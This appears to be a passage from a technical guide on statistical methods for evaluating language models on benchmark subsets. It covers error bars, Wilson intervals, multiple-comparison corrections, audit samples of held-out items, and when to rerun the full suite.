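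Miller treats the questions as a sample from a much larger population. Questions that share a passage provide less information than the same number of questions on separate passages. Accounting for this on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. An evaluator who only wants to reproduce the score on a fixed suite does not need this correction when drawing individual items at random, because the target is the score on those exact passages.

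The usual error bars also need correcting for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious when scores are near 0% or 100%. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the interval has zero width, and for 19 out of 20 it runs from 85% to an impossible 105%.

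They recommend the *Wilson interval* or a Bayesian interval for a single score. For a proportion $\hat{p}$ of correct answers and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

This gives an interval of 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. For comparing two models on a small shared set of questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. These corrections matter most for scores on individual capabilities, since a subset of 200 items may contain only 20 or 30 for some capabilities.

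With more than two models, some gaps will look significant by chance. Eight equally good models form 28 pairs, so tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would find one or two false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and corrects for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such tests, applies a similar correction to a public comparison of models, where a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant.

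Even a full suite can be too small to separate close models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbors were smaller than the 2.8 standard errors in Miller's test, and allowing for similar results within subjects raised the number to six. (Kotawala describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, but Miller derives it for paired comparisons.)

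If the aim is to reproduce a published leaderboard, every pair of models that the subset ranks in the opposite order from the full suite counts as a mistake. When the aim is instead to find the better model, reversing two models that the full suite cannot separate is not clearly a mistake, so the evaluator should count those pairs separately.

### Adding an audit sample

A subset that passed its first test may be less accurate on later models. Evaluators can check this without a full run by drawing an *audit sample*, a random sample of the items outside the subset. Suppose the suite has $N$ items, the subset has $k$ items and a score of $s$, and the audit sample has $a$ items and a score of $\bar{y}$. The estimated full score is

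$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{k}{N}\,s + \frac{N-k}{N}\,\bar{y}.$$

The estimate is unbiased however the subset was chosen, because the audit sample is drawn at random from the items outside it. If items from different benchmarks carry different weights in the suite, the evaluator applies the formula within each benchmark and then combines the results.

Suppose a model scores 70% on a subset of 200 items from a suite of 2,000. The evaluator then tests it on a sample of 300 of the other 1,800 items, and it scores 66%. The estimated full score is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 66, or 66.4%, so the subset score appears to be 3.6 points too high.

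The only uncertainty comes from the 1,500 items that the model didn't take. The standard error of the gap is

$$\frac{1800}{2000}\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{300}\times\frac{1800-300}{1800-1}} \approx 0.0225,$$

or about 2.25 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 4.4 points. The subset score could be anywhere from 0.8 points too low to 8 points too high. The audit has not yet shown a bias, but it has not shown that the subset is accurate either. With a tolerance of 3 points, the question remains open.

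Reducing the margin to 2 points would take an audit sample of about 890 items, bringing the total to more than half of the suite. Alternatively, the evaluator can use a smaller audit sample of 300 items, draw a new one for each model, and combine the results. After five models, the margin for the subset's average error is about 2 points. If the average gap were still 3.6 points, the evaluator could conclude that the subset is too easy for these models.

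Using the same 300 audit items for all five models would be less informative than drawing a new sample for each, because the shared items would shift all the audit scores together. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.4, the margin would be about 3.2 points instead of 2. New samples also give the evaluator more chances to find rare failures. However, reusing the same items allows paired comparisons between the models.

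A simple random draw of 500 items from the suite would estimate the full score with a margin of 3.6 points, compared with 4.4 for the subset and audit together. An evaluator who only wants one model's full score should therefore draw all 500 items at random. The subset and audit are useful together for an evaluator who wants to compare many models on a fixed subset and also check its accuracy.

### When to run the full suite again

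The most direct reason to rerun the full suite is an audit gap clearly larger than the tolerance. Some changes justify a rerun even before an audit shows a problem.

A new model family is a reason to test the subset again, and so is a model that works differently from those used in earlier tests or is much stronger than any of them. Choosing items by embeddings doesn't depend on past models, but the evidence that the chosen items give accurate scores comes from those models.

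A small subset also separates models poorly when their scores are near the ceiling. If two models score 98% and 99% on a subset of 200 items, they differ by two items, and one lucky answer could remove half of the gap. On a full suite of 2,000 items, the same scores mean 40 and 20 failures, which is enough to compare the models properly and look for patterns in what they get wrong. If scores on the full suite are also near the ceiling, the evaluator needs harder items rather than a better subset.

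Changing the prompts, tools or agent software can change which items are hard, so it calls for new runs. In their survey, Ling and colleagues advise evaluators to assess such changes separately from the compression. In practice, this means running one model on the full suite with both the old and new settings.

An evaluator who has saved the panel's answers can test the subset under a new grader without running the models again. Regrading the answers gives new scores for both the full suite and the subset. The subset may have tracked the full suite under the old grader only because that grader's mistakes were evenly spread across the suite.

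The evaluator should also check whether the subset score rises across model versions while the audit score does not. This can happen when developers tune a model on the published subset or its items leak into training data. A full run would show how much of the improvement extends to the other items, but the evaluator would then need a new subset.

### What one or two full runs can show

Many teams cannot afford to test a large panel of models, especially on agent benchmarks. With one or two full runs, they can detect a bad subset but can't confirm that a subset tracks the full suite.

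A single full run gives one signed error for the overall score and one for each capability. The evaluator can still compare these with the errors of 1,000 randomly drawn subsets for the same model. If the chosen subset does worse than nearly all of them, the evaluator has good reason to replace it, but a good result may only mean that the subset suits this one model.

Ling and colleagues show in *Random Is Almost Enough?* that, for random subsets, the errors in two models' estimated scores have the same correlation as the models' results on individual items. With a correlation of 0.4, a subset that overestimates one model's score by 4 points would be expected to overestimate another's by 1.6 points. Knowing the first error narrows the likely range of the second by only about 8%. This is only a rough guide for an embedding-based subset, which is not a random draw, but it shows why subtracting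 the first model's error from every later score would be a mistake.

With full runs of two models, the evaluator can also check whether the subset preserves the gap between their scores. The models should differ as much as possible, for example an older model from one family and a recent one from another. If the subset score is 4 points too high for both, the subset is probably too easy in general but may still be useful for comparisons. If the score is 4 points too high for one and 4 points too low for the other, the gap is off by 8 points and the subset is unsafe for comparing different kinds of model. A rank correlation would be meaningless here because with two models it can only be 1 or −1.

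A full run also makes later audits more precise. Suppose the old version of a product has results on all 2,000 items. Of those items, the new version solves 7% that the old one failed and fails 3% that the old one solved. The evaluator can estimate the average change from the audit items and add it to the old version's full-suite score. With the same 300 audit items, the margin is about 2.9 points, compared with 4.4 for estimating the new score from scratch.

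If the budget covers only two full runs, it may be better to save them for the final choice. The team can use the subset to reject clearly weaker versions, then run the full suite on the two best. The full runs will show which finalist has the higher full score, but not whether the subset rejected a better version earlier. To reduce that risk, the team should treat versions as tied when their gap on the subset is within its margin of error, and add random items until it can separate them.
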